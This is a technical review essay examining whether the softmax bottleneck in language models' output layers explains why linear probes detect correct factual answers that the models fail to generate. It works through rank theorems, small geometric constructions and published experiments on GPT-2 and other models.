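# Whether the softmax bottleneck explains factual probe–generation gaps in large language models

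## The gap and the output-layer explanation for it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the network computes along the way. On factual questions, the probe can often distinguish the right answer from wrong ones even when the model's own reply is wrong. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found such a gap in all three open-weight models it tested, with an average relative gap of 40%. One candidate explanation is the softmax bottleneck. The network's last layer turns a few thousand numbers into scores for a hundred thousand or more pieces of text, so it cannot produce every pattern of scores.

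Some evidence for unexpressed facts comes from sources other than probes. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that gives the model only the first token of an answer and has it complete the rest. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) estimated from model responses that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of the facts in their benchmark but often fail to recall them. If that is roughly right, further gains in accuracy depend largely on helping models recall facts they already encode. The remedy depends on where the answer gets lost, because an output layer that is too narrow calls for a different architecture, while a badly placed threshold might need only one number changed.

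### One question on its way through a model

One question in Gekhman and colleagues' test set is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

A tokenizer first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of V entries, where V is the vocabulary size. The network replaces each token with a list of d numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer changes every list a little, partly using the lists at earlier positions, so the list at the end of the question comes to carry information about the whole question. These lists are called hidden states, and d is the hidden size. The last hidden state, after the final layer and a rescaling step, is h. The largest GPT-2 model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a hidden size of 1,600 and 48 layers (nostalgebraist,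 2020, *interpreting GPT*). Recent models typically have a hidden size of a few thousand and a vocabulary of 100,000 or more.

The output layer, W, is a matrix with V rows and d columns, one row for each token. (Papers also call it the unembedding, the LM head or the readout.) The score of token v, its logit, is the dot product of the hidden state with that token's row:

$$\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$$

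The softmax function then turns the V logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{\ell_u}}$$

Finally, a decoding rule picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model appends the token to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

The softmax never changes the order of the scores. Which of two tokens a and b comes out ahead therefore depends only on the logit margin between them,

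$$m = h \cdot (w_a - w_b),$$

and on whether m is above or below zero. The matrix W is the same for every question, and only h changes.

### What a linear probe is and what it can see

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability, such as the probability that an answer is correct. To train one, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples, stores the hidden states, and fits the probe's weights by logistic regression, leaving the model unchanged. The arithmetic is nearly the same as for a single row of W, but the probe's weights are trained on labelled answers for one task, while W has to work for every context in the training text.

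Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. If they had included questions that the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model has the fact at all, rather than to tell two candidate answers apart. They also filtered the training questions so that no test fact leaked into the probe.

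The choice of layer also matters. Gekhman and colleagues trained one probe per layer and kept the one that did best on a separate development set. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, a study of yes/no questions about cause and effect, Ding and Zhang (2026) also searched for the best layer. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model holds some information anywhere, but a poor way to test the output layer, because a probe in the middle of the network reads a hidden state that W never receives, and the layers in between may discard the information or change its form. Only a probe on h has the same input as W. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used probes on h in *Learning to Read Out*.

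The token position a probe reads matters at least as much. Some probes read the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer token. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes one by Cencerrado and colleagues, which predicts whether the model's eventual answer will be correct but not what that answer will be. Gekhman and colleagues feed in the question followed by a candidate answer, such as "Volvo Buses", and their probe judges the pair from the hidden state after the answer. Recognising a right answer is probably easier than producing it. The output layer at that position also predicts whatever comes after the answer, so the probe and the model's answer probabilities draw on different hidden states.

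A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe found in producing its own answer. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, trained probes on random labels for reasoning tasks with three possible answers and got 30–34% accuracy, about chance. That rules out a probe flexible enough to fit anything, but it does not show that the model uses the information.

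### The gap, and three things "generation" can mean

The probe–generation gap is the amount by which a probe identifies correct answers better than the model's own output does. Ding and Zhang subtract one accuracy from the other. Gekhman and colleagues instead collect many candidate answers to a question, form every pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate, and compute

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

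once with the probe's scores and once with scores from the model's output. For the Volvo question and the model Gemma 2 9B, the scores were these:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
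| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The size of the gap depends on what counts as the model's output, and there are at least three candidates.

One is the sampled answer, the text the model outputs. In 1,000 samples Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses", though it did produce "Volvo". Sampled text depends on the decoding rule and can fail for mundane reasons. For example, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked an 8-billion-parameter model 1,200 YES-or-NO questions, and 113 of its replies contained neither word.

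Another measure is the probability the model assigns to the answer. A researcher can compute this for any candidate, even one the model would never sample, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. This removes the randomness of sampling. But a long name still scores well only if every one of its tokens is likely, and "BMW" and "BMW Group" split the probability of the same opening token.

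The full set of logits holds more information than either. At any position there are V scores, and a researcher can compare two of them and ignore the rest, or shift one by a constant. P(True) is a measurement of this kind. The researcher gives the model a new prompt containing the question and a candidate answer, asks whether the candidate is correct, and takes the probability of the token for "correct" as the score. (Gekhman and colleagues used the letters A and B for the two verdicts.) In the Volvo case, P(True) ranks five pairs correctly, while the answer's probability ranks three. Both scores pass through the same W, so its width alone can't explain the difference, although choosing between two verdicts is much less demanding for a narrow layer than choosing among all possible names.

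The relevant comparison for the output-layer explanation is between the probe and the logits, because W determines the logits but not the steps that follow. If the right answer has the highest logit but the generated text is wrong, the error comes from the decoding or the format.

### The explanation and the three claims inside it

The output-layer explanation is that the layers have computed the answer, since a probe finds it in their hidden states, but the model can fail to express it when the matrix W and the softmax convert h into text. With a hidden size of 4,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, W can produce only the logit patterns in a 4,000-dimensional subspace of a 100,000-dimensional space, which excludes almost every conceivable pattern. When a question requires an excluded pattern, the model can only produce one inside the subspace, and the right answer can lose however clearly h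 encodes it. On this account, improving the earlier layers would not help.

Yan and colleagues name the softmax bottleneck and poor alignment of the output layer as explanations for cases where a probe finds an answer that the model does not output. An earlier paper, *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023), linked the bottleneck to the factuality of summaries. It also concluded, from examples given to GPT-3.5, that the bottleneck still affects larger models, but less.

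The argument runs together three claims that need separate tests.

The expressivity claim is that no hidden state yields the right distribution, whatever the earlier layers compute. Only this claim is the softmax bottleneck as Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) defined it in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. If d is too small relative to the rank of the true log-probabilities, the model's distribution must differ from the true one in at least one context. This definition requires an exact match across the whole vocabulary, so a model can fall short of it and still put the right token first every time. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) and *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) argue that the limit does not affect the top of the distribution.

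If limited expressivity in the output layer explains the gap, the gap should be larger in models whose hidden size is small relative to their vocabulary. It should also be larger when many tokens share the probability than when one token should get nearly all of it, which fits poorly with a gap on factual questions that have a single right answer. The gap should shrink with a wider output layer, or with a more expressive one such as the mixture of softmaxes that Yang and colleagues proposed, which averages several softmax distributions.

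Linear probes also pose a problem for this claim. Suppose a linear probe on h separates right from wrong on a set of YES/NO questions. If the YES and NO rows of W were replaced with rows whose difference equals the probe's weights, the output layer would do as well as the probe, up to a constant offset, without being widened. A defender of the expressivity claim has to argue that W cannot include those rows because it needs the same d dimensions for everything else.

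Godey and Artzi's training claim is that the output layer loses part of the error signal during learning. Each prediction produces V error terms, one per token, which pass back through W to reach the rest of the network. W reduces these V numbers to d, and the earlier layers never receive what is lost. If this is right, a network with a wider output layer and otherwise identical layers should learn faster, and a network with a narrow output layer should fail on some tasks that the layer can express. The claim does not by itself predict a probe–generation gap, because a poor training signal should also make the hidden states worse, lowering the probe's accuracy along with the output's. To explain the gap, the damage would have to be greater at the output than in the hidden states.

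The readout claim is that W is wide enough, but its learned weights are wrong for the question at hand. He et al. give an example from Pythia-1B, an open model with public training snapshots. They took the hidden state that an early snapshot computes for "The keys to the cabinet". That state favours "is" when multiplied by the early snapshot's output layer, but "are" when multiplied by the finished model's. The two output layers have the same width and differ only in their weights.

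A readout can fail because its direction or its threshold is wrong. If the direction is wrong, the logit margin does not rank right answers above wrong ones, even though a probe on the same hidden state does. The margin can also rank them well but be almost always on the same side of zero, which means the threshold is wrong. Villuri and colleagues found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model answered YES to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion follows from its premises, although the correct answer to half of them was NO. Yet its YES–NO margin was higher for the valid conclusion than for the invalid one in about 89% of pairs.

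Some authors also use "bottleneck" for readout failures. *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, by Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, traces counting errors to a geometric obstacle at the readout, which need not involve rank.

The claims come apart most clearly in what should happen to the gap when someone intervenes on the output layer:

| Claim | Widen the layer | Refit it at the same width | Add a constant to some logits |
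|---|---|---|---|
| Expressivity | Gap shrinks | Gap stays, or moves to other questions | Almost no change |
| Training | Gap may shrink, if the layer is wide from the start of training | Helps only if the layer itself learned badly | Almost no change |
| Readout: direction | Unnecessary | Gap shrinks | Almost no change |
| Readout: threshold | Unnecessary | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks |

Two other outcomes would rule out the output layer as the cause. If no probe at any layer beats the logits, there is no gap to explain. If a probe succeeds in the middle of the network but fails on h, the later layers lost the answer, or at least its linear form, before W was applied.

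## Theory: what a narrow output layer can express when there is one right answer

The expressivity claim rests on a correct theorem about matrix rank that applies to practically every large language model. The theorem is about matching next-token distributions exactly. To answer a factual question with one right answer, though, a model only has to give the right token nearly all of the probability. In principle, two dimensions are enough for that, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

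### The rank limit, step by step

Take N contexts, meaning N different texts that a model might have to continue. The model computes one hidden state of d numbers for each. Stack these as the rows of a matrix H, with N rows and d columns. Multiplying H by the transposed output layer gives all the logits at once, with one row per context and one column per token:

$$L = H W^\top$$

The rank of a matrix is the size of the smallest set of rows whose weighted sums can produce every row of the matrix. Each row of L is a sum of the same d rows (the columns of W, written as rows), weighted by the numbers in the hidden state. So L has rank at most d, however many contexts there are and however powerful the layers that compute H are.

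The softmax hardly changes this. Taking the logarithm of a softmax probability gives

$$\log P(v) = \ell_v - \log \sum_u e^{\ell_u}$$

and the subtracted term is the same for every token in a given context. If z is the column of these N terms and **1** is a column of V ones, then

$$\log P = H W^\top - z\,\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The second matrix has rank one, so the log-probabilities have rank at most d + 1.

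Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018) derive the same limit geometrically in *Sigsoftmax*. The log-probabilities for any context are the logits minus a multiple of the all-ones vector, so they lie in the space spanned by that vector and the d columns of W. This is because the logarithm undoes the softmax's exponential, and the only nonlinear term left is the constant subtracted from every logit.

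The limit can also be expressed as a set of equations that every output of the model satisfies. Each equation fixes a weighted sum of the log-probabilities at zero. At least V − d − 1 of them are independent, which is 95,999 for a hidden size (d) of 4,000 and a vocabulary (V) of 100,000. Whether they severely restrict the model depends on which log-probabilities they relate.

### The theorem and its conditions

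Yang and colleagues compare the model's matrix with A, the N-by-V matrix of true log-probabilities, which has one row per context. They assume every true probability is above zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and a softmax with finite logits never outputs zero.

Adding a constant to all the logits in a row leaves the softmax unchanged, so the model doesn't have to produce A itself. Any matrix that differs from A by one constant per row will do. The ranks of all these shifted matrices differ from each other by at most one. If the earlier layers can compute any function at all, an exact match is possible precisely when d is at least the smallest of those ranks. The softmax bottleneck follows:

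$$\text{if } d < \operatorname{rank}(A) - 1, \text{ then } P_\theta(\cdot \mid c) \neq P^*(\cdot \mid c) \text{ for some context } c$$

where P* is the true distribution and P_θ the model's, for any choice of the model's parameters θ.

The conclusion is weak for this question because it sets no minimum size for the difference and does not identify the tokens involved. It would hold even for a model whose only error was to give an absurd continuation a probability of one in a billion instead of two in a billion.

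Yang and colleagues only hypothesize that real language meets the condition on the rank, because nobody has access to the true distribution. They argue that continuations depend heavily on context. For example, "korea" often follows "north" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on US domestic history. The hypothesis is almost certainly true, but partly for an uninteresting reason. Rank counts independent directions regardless of how much each one contributes, so adding a little random noise to any matrix, however simple, gives it full rank. Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, note that a narrow softmax layer can match almost no distributions exactly.

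A quiz with one clear answer per question gives a log-probability matrix of the highest possible rank, so if rank measured how hard questions are to answer, no data could be harder. Suppose there are V questions, each with a different token as its answer, and the right token should get probability p while the others share the rest equally. The matrix then has log p on its diagonal and one smaller value everywhere else, so its rank is V. Matching these probabilities exactly takes V − 1 dimensions.

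### Four tokens on a square

A small example makes it possible to see what actually goes wrong. Let there be four tokens and a hidden size of two, with the rows of W at the corners of a square:

$$w_1 = (1,0),\quad w_2 = (0,1),\quad w_3 = (-1,0),\quad w_4 = (0,-1)$$

Each of four tokens is the right answer to one of four questions. The target distribution for each question gives the right token a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The matrix of target log probabilities has about −0.03 on the diagonal and −4.61 elsewhere, and its rank is 4. A model with a two-dimensional hidden state can only produce log-probability matrices of rank 3 or less, so it can't match the targets exactly.

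Here V − d − 1 is 1, so there is a single equation to satisfy, and it is easy to find. Opposite corners cancel, which means that the logits of tokens 1 and 3 always add up to zero, as do those of tokens 2 and 4. In terms of probabilities,

$$p_1\,p_3 = p_2\,p_4$$

When token 1 is correct, no hidden state can produce the target distribution, because the left side is 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0097 and the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

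Now let the hidden state point straight at the right token, with length α. The logits are α for that token, zero for its two neighbours and −α for the opposite corner, so

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + 2 + e^{-\alpha}}$$

This reaches 0.97 at a length of about 4.18. By symmetry the same W and the same length work for all four questions.

| | Right token | Each neighbour | Opposite token |
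|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hidden state of length 4.18 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0.0002 |
| Hidden state of length 3.89 | 0.960 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |

At length 4.18 the whole violation falls on the wrong answers. The neighbours get too much and the opposite token too little, and in total about one percentage point of probability is in the wrong place. There is a general bound behind this. If a model gives the right token its correct probability p, then only 1 − p is left over, so at most 1 − p can be misplaced. The closer the target is to one-hot, the less the rank limit can matter. (A third dimension would remove the error altogether. With the four tokens at the corners of a regular tetrahedron and a hidden state of length 3.43, the match is exact.)

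The square looks like a serious failure, though, when measured on the log matrix. At length 4.18, the error in the log-probability is zero for the right token, 0.4 for each neighbour and 3.8 for the opposite corner. Ganea and colleagues point out that squared error in log-probabilities gives most weight to the tail of a distribution and very little to the most likely token. Arguments based on rank emphasise the tail in the same way.

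The last row of the table shows what training would aim for. Training minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability the model gave to the token that came next, which is not the same as getting the top probability right. Ganea and colleagues proved that, for a fixed W, the lowest achievable cross-entropy comes from the flattest (highest-entropy) distribution with the same average token vector as the target. In the square, the average vector has length 0.96 in the direction of the right token, which gives a hidden state of length 3.89. The right token's probability falls by one percentage point, which reduces the error on the other tokens, but it is still 49 times as likely as either neighbour.

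With a target like this one, training would not sacrifice the right answer to fit the rest. A model that doesn't rank the right token first gives it a probability of at most one half. That adds at least 0.97 × ln 2, or about 0.67, to the cross-entropy on that question, whereas the total for the solution in the last row is about 0.20.

### Two dimensions for any vocabulary

Godey and Artzi generalize the square in their Proposition A.4. With a hidden size of at least two, weights exist that bring the probability of the most likely token as close as one wants to its true value, for any vocabulary size. The proof is short:

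1. Place the rows of W at distinct points on the unit circle, one for each token.
2. For each context, take the row of the token that should come first and multiply it by a number α ≥ 0. Use the result as the hidden state.
3. The dot product of that row with itself is 1, and its dot product with any other row is the cosine of the angle between them, which is below 1. So for any α above zero, the intended token has the highest logit.
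4. At α = 0 all the logits are equal and the token has probability 1/V. As α grows, its probability approaches 1.
5. The most likely of V tokens always has a true probability between 1/V and 1. The softmax is continuous, so some α gets arbitrarily close to it.

If d is larger than two, the construction sets the remaining coordinates to zero. It uses the same W for every context, as a real model must.

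Two dimensions is also the minimum. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) considers targets that divide the probability equally among k tokens. Its Theorem 7 shows that, given a vocabulary somewhat larger than 2k, a model with d dimensions can approximate all such targets arbitrarily closely if and only if d ≥ 2k. One right answer (k = 1) therefore needs two dimensions, and targets with several likely answers need more.

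Their proof treats the rows of W as the corners of a many-sided solid, a polytope. A set of tokens can share the top logit, ahead of all others, exactly when their rows form a face of the solid, and for a single token this means that its row must be a corner. In one dimension the rows lie on a line, which has only two ends, so at most two tokens can ever come first. In two dimensions there is room for any number of corners. Besides the circle, one can put token v at the point (t_v, t_v²) on a parabola, with a different number t_v for each token. The hidden state (2t_y, −1) then gives token v the logit

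$$2t_y t_v - t_v^2 = t_y^2 - (t_v - t_y)^2$$

which is largest when v is the right token y.

The rank limit can also be removed without changing the top token. Kanai and colleagues propose an alternative to the softmax that multiplies each exponential by a sigmoid, an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. The logarithm of the result is no longer linear in the logits, so the d + 1 limit disappears. Ganea and colleagues remove the limit by applying a learned nonlinear function to the logits before the softmax. Both functions are increasing, so they never change the order of the scores. Adding either one to a trained model would therefore lift the rank limit and leave its greedy answers the same. If a greedy answer is still wrong after this change, it is hard to blame on the rank limit, although retraining the model with the new function could change its answers.

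An answer of several tokens adds little difficulty as long as there is one right way to write it, because each position has its own hidden state and the proposition applies to each separately. In a standard transformer, the final-layer hidden state feeds only into W, so moving it towards the right token does not interfere with predictions at other positions.

### The top m tokens

Basri and Jacobs extend the analysis from the most likely token to the m most likely tokens. They derive bounds showing that even a randomly initialized output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for these tokens, with "rather large values of m". Their experiments on random and trained matrices support this.

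They also derive upper bounds on how many probabilities any trained output matrix can specify. A limit must exist because a hidden state has only d numbers, so it can't set more than d probabilities independently. For a question with one right answer, m is 1, which is far below the limit.

The result for random matrices is probably more relevant to real models than Proposition A.4, because it doesn't require a special arrangement of the tokens. If nearly any W that is wide enough works, it matters less that nobody designs W by hand.

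### Tokens that can never come first

Proposition A.4 is about weights that someone could choose, but a trained model might have worse ones. If three tokens' output embeddings form a triangle and a fourth token's embedding lies inside it, the fourth token's logit is always a weighted average of the other three, so it can't exceed the largest of them. No hidden state can then put that token first, and if it is the right answer, greedy decoding will always get the question wrong. This would be a true failure of expressivity for that W, even though a better W of the same width exists.

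Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models, 7 of them language models and 143 translation models, for tokens that no hidden state can give the highest score. For each token, their program starts with a hidden state equal to the token's row of W. If another token scores higher, the program reflects the hidden state across the boundary between the two and tries again. If the token still doesn't score highest after a set number of steps, the program switches to a slower, exact method. This method either finds a hidden state with coordinates between −100 and 100 that gives the token the highest score or proves that none exists in that range.

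Grivas and colleagues found that none of the 7 language models had a token that could never be the top prediction. Thirteen translation models did, but the affected tokens were rare and mostly noise, and the researchers don't expect them to affect translation quality. These models had hidden sizes of at most about a thousand. Earlier work they cite found that the related problem of unfairly low probabilities faded as the hidden size grew to 200, so there is little reason to expect more such tokens in today's wider models.

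This is more direct evidence than the circle construction because it concerns trained output layers. But it leaves open whether the network ever computes the hidden state that the search found.

### How much precision the construction needs

A literal circle would be useless for a real vocabulary. If 100,000 tokens were spaced evenly around it, neighbouring rows would be almost identical, and a hidden state would need a length of about two billion to give one token a probability of 0.97. The top logits would also be around two billion and would differ by only about 4. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 128 apart, so the right token could easily tie with its neighbours.

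The construction also badly distorts the rest of the distribution, which matters because training penalizes errors in every probability and Proposition A.4 controls only one. A token a quarter of the way round the circle would have a logit two billion below the top one, so the first time it appeared in the training text, the loss would be about two billion.

Both problems come from using only two dimensions. Zucchet and colleagues note a similar weakness in their own exact construction, where the winning margin shrinks quickly as the number of tokens sharing the top, k, grows. They therefore prove a second, more robust result (Theorem 8). With random output weights and a vocabulary of size V, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(V/k) is enough even if the hidden state is somewhat off target, though the resulting distribution has a small error. For a single right answer, this number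 grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, so a hidden size of several thousand would be enough even if the constant of proportionality, which the theorem leaves unspecified, were in the hundreds.

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. With 4,000 dimensions and 100,000 random rows of length 1, a hidden state of length about 15 along the correct token's row gives that token a probability of 0.97 and spreads the remaining 0.03 fairly evenly over the other tokens.

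A smaller objection is that the proof allows the hidden state to have any length, while real models rescale it just before the output layer, which roughly fixes its length. Meeting this constraint requires about one more dimension. If every row of W is zero in some coordinate, that coordinate can hold any excess length without affecting the logits. Where the logits need to be larger, the rows of W can be made longer.

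### When the hidden states are given

In all of these constructions, the hidden states are chosen to suit W. In a real network, W is applied to whatever hidden states the earlier layers produce, so a defender of the expressivity claim can still object that W lacks the capacity to use the direction that a probe finds.

Zucchet and colleagues studied an extreme version of this, in which the hidden states are random and only W can adapt. They proved upper and lower bounds showing that the number of contexts with one right answer that W can handle is proportional to d × V, the number of entries in W, up to logarithmic factors. In their experiments, the capacity of trained output layers also grew in proportion to the number of entries. For a hidden size of 4,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, this scaling gives a capacity on the order of 400 million contexts.

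The objection is partly right, because W does have limited capacity. Training texts contain trillions of tokens, and no W of this size could memorize a separate answer for each position if the hidden states were random. But this limit differs from the rank limit because it depends on the number of weights. It also no longer applies if the earlier layers give similar hidden states to contexts with the same answer, which is much of what they learn to do. The case that matters for the probe–generation gap requires little of this capacity. If a linear probe works across thousands of questions, the earlier layers have already arranged the hidden states for those questions so that one direction separates right from wrong.

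### Suitable weights exist, but does training find them?

An experiment by Ganea and colleagues shows that fitting can fail to put the correct token on top even when the output layer can express it. They drew 100,000 random distributions over an artificial vocabulary and fitted one output matrix W to all of them. Each distribution had its own freely adjustable hidden state, with no network producing it. By Proposition A.4, a hidden size of two or more is enough to put the correct token on top in every case. Yet the fitted models often had the wrong token on top when the hidden size was small and the vocabulary large.

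The distributions in this experiment were far from one-hot, however. With 10,000 tokens, the most likely one would typically have a probability of around half a percent, so a slight misfit is enough to change which token ranks first. Minimizing cross-entropy also does little to preserve a lead that small. The experiment is good evidence that training can miss the top token when many tokens are almost equally likely, but weak evidence about questions with one clear answer.

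Zucchet and colleagues tested small transformers on contexts with many possible next words and contexts with only one. They used word statistics from a corpus of children's stories to generate text in which the two preceding words determine the probabilities of the next, so they knew the true distribution for every context. Their standard model had 4 layers and 4 million parameters. A larger hidden size clearly improved predictions where many words could follow, but made almost no difference where only one could. More parameters overall, or longer training, helped in both cases. This is what we would expect if hidden size doesn't limit single-answer predictions, but experiments on models this small can't establish whether the same is true of large ones.

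However, training can fail even when the output layer can express the right answer. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single token, so there is exactly one right continuation after the first token. Proposition A.4 guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training worked less well as the vocabulary grew, and for the largest vocabularies it failed at every learning rate they tried.

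## Theory and tests: questions with several likely answers

The expressivity claim is stronger when several tokens should share the probability. Some factual questions, such as "Name a country that borders France", have several right answers. Others have one answer that can start with different tokens, such as "USA", "United" and "America". A model with incomplete knowledge may also have reason to split its probability between candidates.

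Some errors on such questions come from decoding rather than the output layer. Suppose the right answer can start with any of three tokens, each with 20% probability, while a wrong answer can start with only one, with 30% probability. Greedy decoding picks the wrong answer, even though the right one is twice as likely overall. A wider output layer wouldn't fix this, because the distribution already favors the right answer.

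### Two right answers on the square

Suppose tokens 1 and 3, at opposite corners of the four-token square, are both right and should be equally likely. Their logits always add up to zero, so if they are equal, both are zero. The logits of tokens 2 and 4 also add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or higher, and that wrong token gets at least as much probability as either right one. If tokens 2 and 4 have logits b and −b, then

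$$p_1 = p_3 = \frac{1}{2 + e^{b} + e^{-b}} \le \frac{1}{4}$$

Tokens at neighbouring corners don't have this problem. A hidden state halfway between tokens 1 and 2 raises the logits of both, and their probabilities approach 0.5 each as the hidden state gets longer.

The average-vector result from Ganea and colleagues gives the best fit for other targets too:

| Case | Target for tokens 1–4 | Best fit |
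|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, equal | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | approaches the target |
| Opposite corners, equal | 0.50, 0, 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Opposite corners, unequal | 0.60, 0, 0.40, 0 | 0.36, 0.24, 0.16, 0.24 |
| Three candidates | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 |

In the third case, greedy decoding still gives a right answer, but sampling gives a wrong one 48% of the time, and the second right answer ranks below both wrong ones. The last case is the most favourable to the expressivity claim. Token 1 should rank first, but the best fit ranks token 2 first. Some hidden states rank token 1 first, but they have a higher cross-entropy, so training moves the model away from them.

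Two dimensions is an extreme case. By the 2k threshold that Zucchet and colleagues proved, four dimensions are enough for every pair of equally likely tokens, given a well-chosen W. In a real model, training would have to arrange the rows of W that way.

### Words in a parallelogram

Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, argue that it often doesn't. Their main example is a sentence in which a jester debates whether to bow first to a woman or to a king. It breaks off just before the jester's choice, so the next word should be "woman" or "king". But the rows for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" tend to form a parallelogram, because a context that favours "queen" over "king" usually favours "woman" over "man" to a similar degree. "King" and "woman" sit at opposite corners of it, so

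$$w_{\text{king}} + w_{\text{woman}} = w_{\text{queen}} + w_{\text{man}}$$

and any hidden state gives the two pairs the same total logit. The two right words can't both beat both wrong ones, and a larger hidden size doesn't help as long as the equation holds. More generally, Chang and McCallum proved that whenever the rows of a group of words are linearly dependent and lie on one side of a plane through the origin, there is some subset of the words that can't have positive logits above all the others.

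In practice the equation holds only approximately. If the two sides differ by a small vector ε, the logit of the less likely right word can exceed that of the more likely wrong word by at most half of h · ε. In Chang and McCallum's example, ε has a length of at most 0.01 and h a length of at most 20, so the difference in logits is at most 0.1 and the right word is at most about 1.1 times as likely as the wrong one. For it to be ten times as likely, h · ε would have to be at least 4.6.

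How close real models come to exact linear dependence therefore has to be measured. Chang and McCallum compared related words with randomly chosen ones in three GPT models and two T5 models. The related words were closer to linear dependence in all five, and larger size did not reliably reduce this dependence. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, analogy words were more independent than in GPT-2 Small, but groups of similar words were less independent.

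This is an odd expressivity failure. With the trained W, no hidden state produces the right distribution because of how W's rows are arranged. Extra width would not necessarily change that arrangement, and a different W of the same width could avoid it.

### Tests on GPT-2

To test the geometry, Chang and McCallum inserted two words from an analogy into sentence templates and fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to predict either one. They kept the output rows frozen and tested on word pairs not in the training set. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, where lower is better. Their remedy, the multi-facet softmax, averages three softmax distributions, like the mixture of softmaxes. It also uses hidden states from three layers and three positions, and for one of the distributions it splits the vocabulary into four groups so that interfering words often fall into different groups.

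The remedy cut perplexity from 2.30 to 1.74 on opposite corners of the parallelogram, such as "king" and "woman", but only from 2.11 to 1.92 on neighbouring corners, such as "king" and "queen". The geometry predicts this difference, so I consider it the best experimental evidence for the effect.

 

In one template, the speaker has been to both Paris and Germany and is about to name the favourite. The standard layer gave "Paris" a probability of 89%, "France" 4.5% and "Germany" 3.3%. It ranked "France", a wrong answer, above "Germany", but its top-ranked word was a right answer. The multi-facet version gave "Paris" 54% and "Germany" 39%.

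On ordinary text the gains were smaller and harder to attribute to removing the rank limit. The remedy lowered GPT-2 Small's perplexity on web text from 18.72 to 18.29. Chang and McCallum got about half of that gain by giving a single softmax the extra hidden states, which leaves the rank limit in place. Kanai and colleagues' alternative to the softmax, which removes the rank limit but keeps the tokens in the same order of probability, gave mixed results and made GPT-2 Medium slightly worse. The remedy's gain was three to five times as large in contexts where the multi-facet model's distribution had several peaks, but such contexts were only 6–10% of the total, so by these figures they account for about a quarter of the overall gain.

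Two further tests come closer to factual questions. The first, ProtoQA, is a set of common-sense questions with several accepted answers, such as "Name something that people usually do before they leave for work?" When only the top answer counted, GPT-2 Medium scored 34.1% with either the standard or the multi-facet softmax. When the top three answers counted, it scored 35.2% with the standard softmax and 36.7% with the multi-facet version. The second test used sentences with one right ending, such as "Miami is not in Wisconsin but is in", where the analogy structure helps. Here the standard softmax did best, with a perplexity of 2.50 against 2.88 for the multi-facet version.

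Some of their examples do show the standard layer missing the next word when only one word is right. In a passage about a company's products "now referred to as Elastic", the next word was "Elastic" again. The standard layer didn't rank it in the top three, while the multi-facet version ranked it first with 22% probability. These are selected examples, and the improvement may come from the extra hidden states. In both examples of this kind, the missed word had already appeared in the text.

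### Copying words from the context

A pointer network can handle such repetitions by scoring words in the context separately. It compares the current hidden state with the hidden states at the places where a word occurred, rather than with the word's fixed row in W. "King" and "woman" can then both score highly without raising the score of "queen".

*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* describes a simpler version that keeps the fixed rows but uses one projection of the hidden state for words in the context and another for all other words. This version performed about as well as full pointer networks on GPT-2, which suggests that the gain comes from the second projection rather than from looking back at earlier hidden states. A combined version was 21% more likely than the standard layer to copy names from the context and 9% more likely to produce names that occurred in the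 real continuation.

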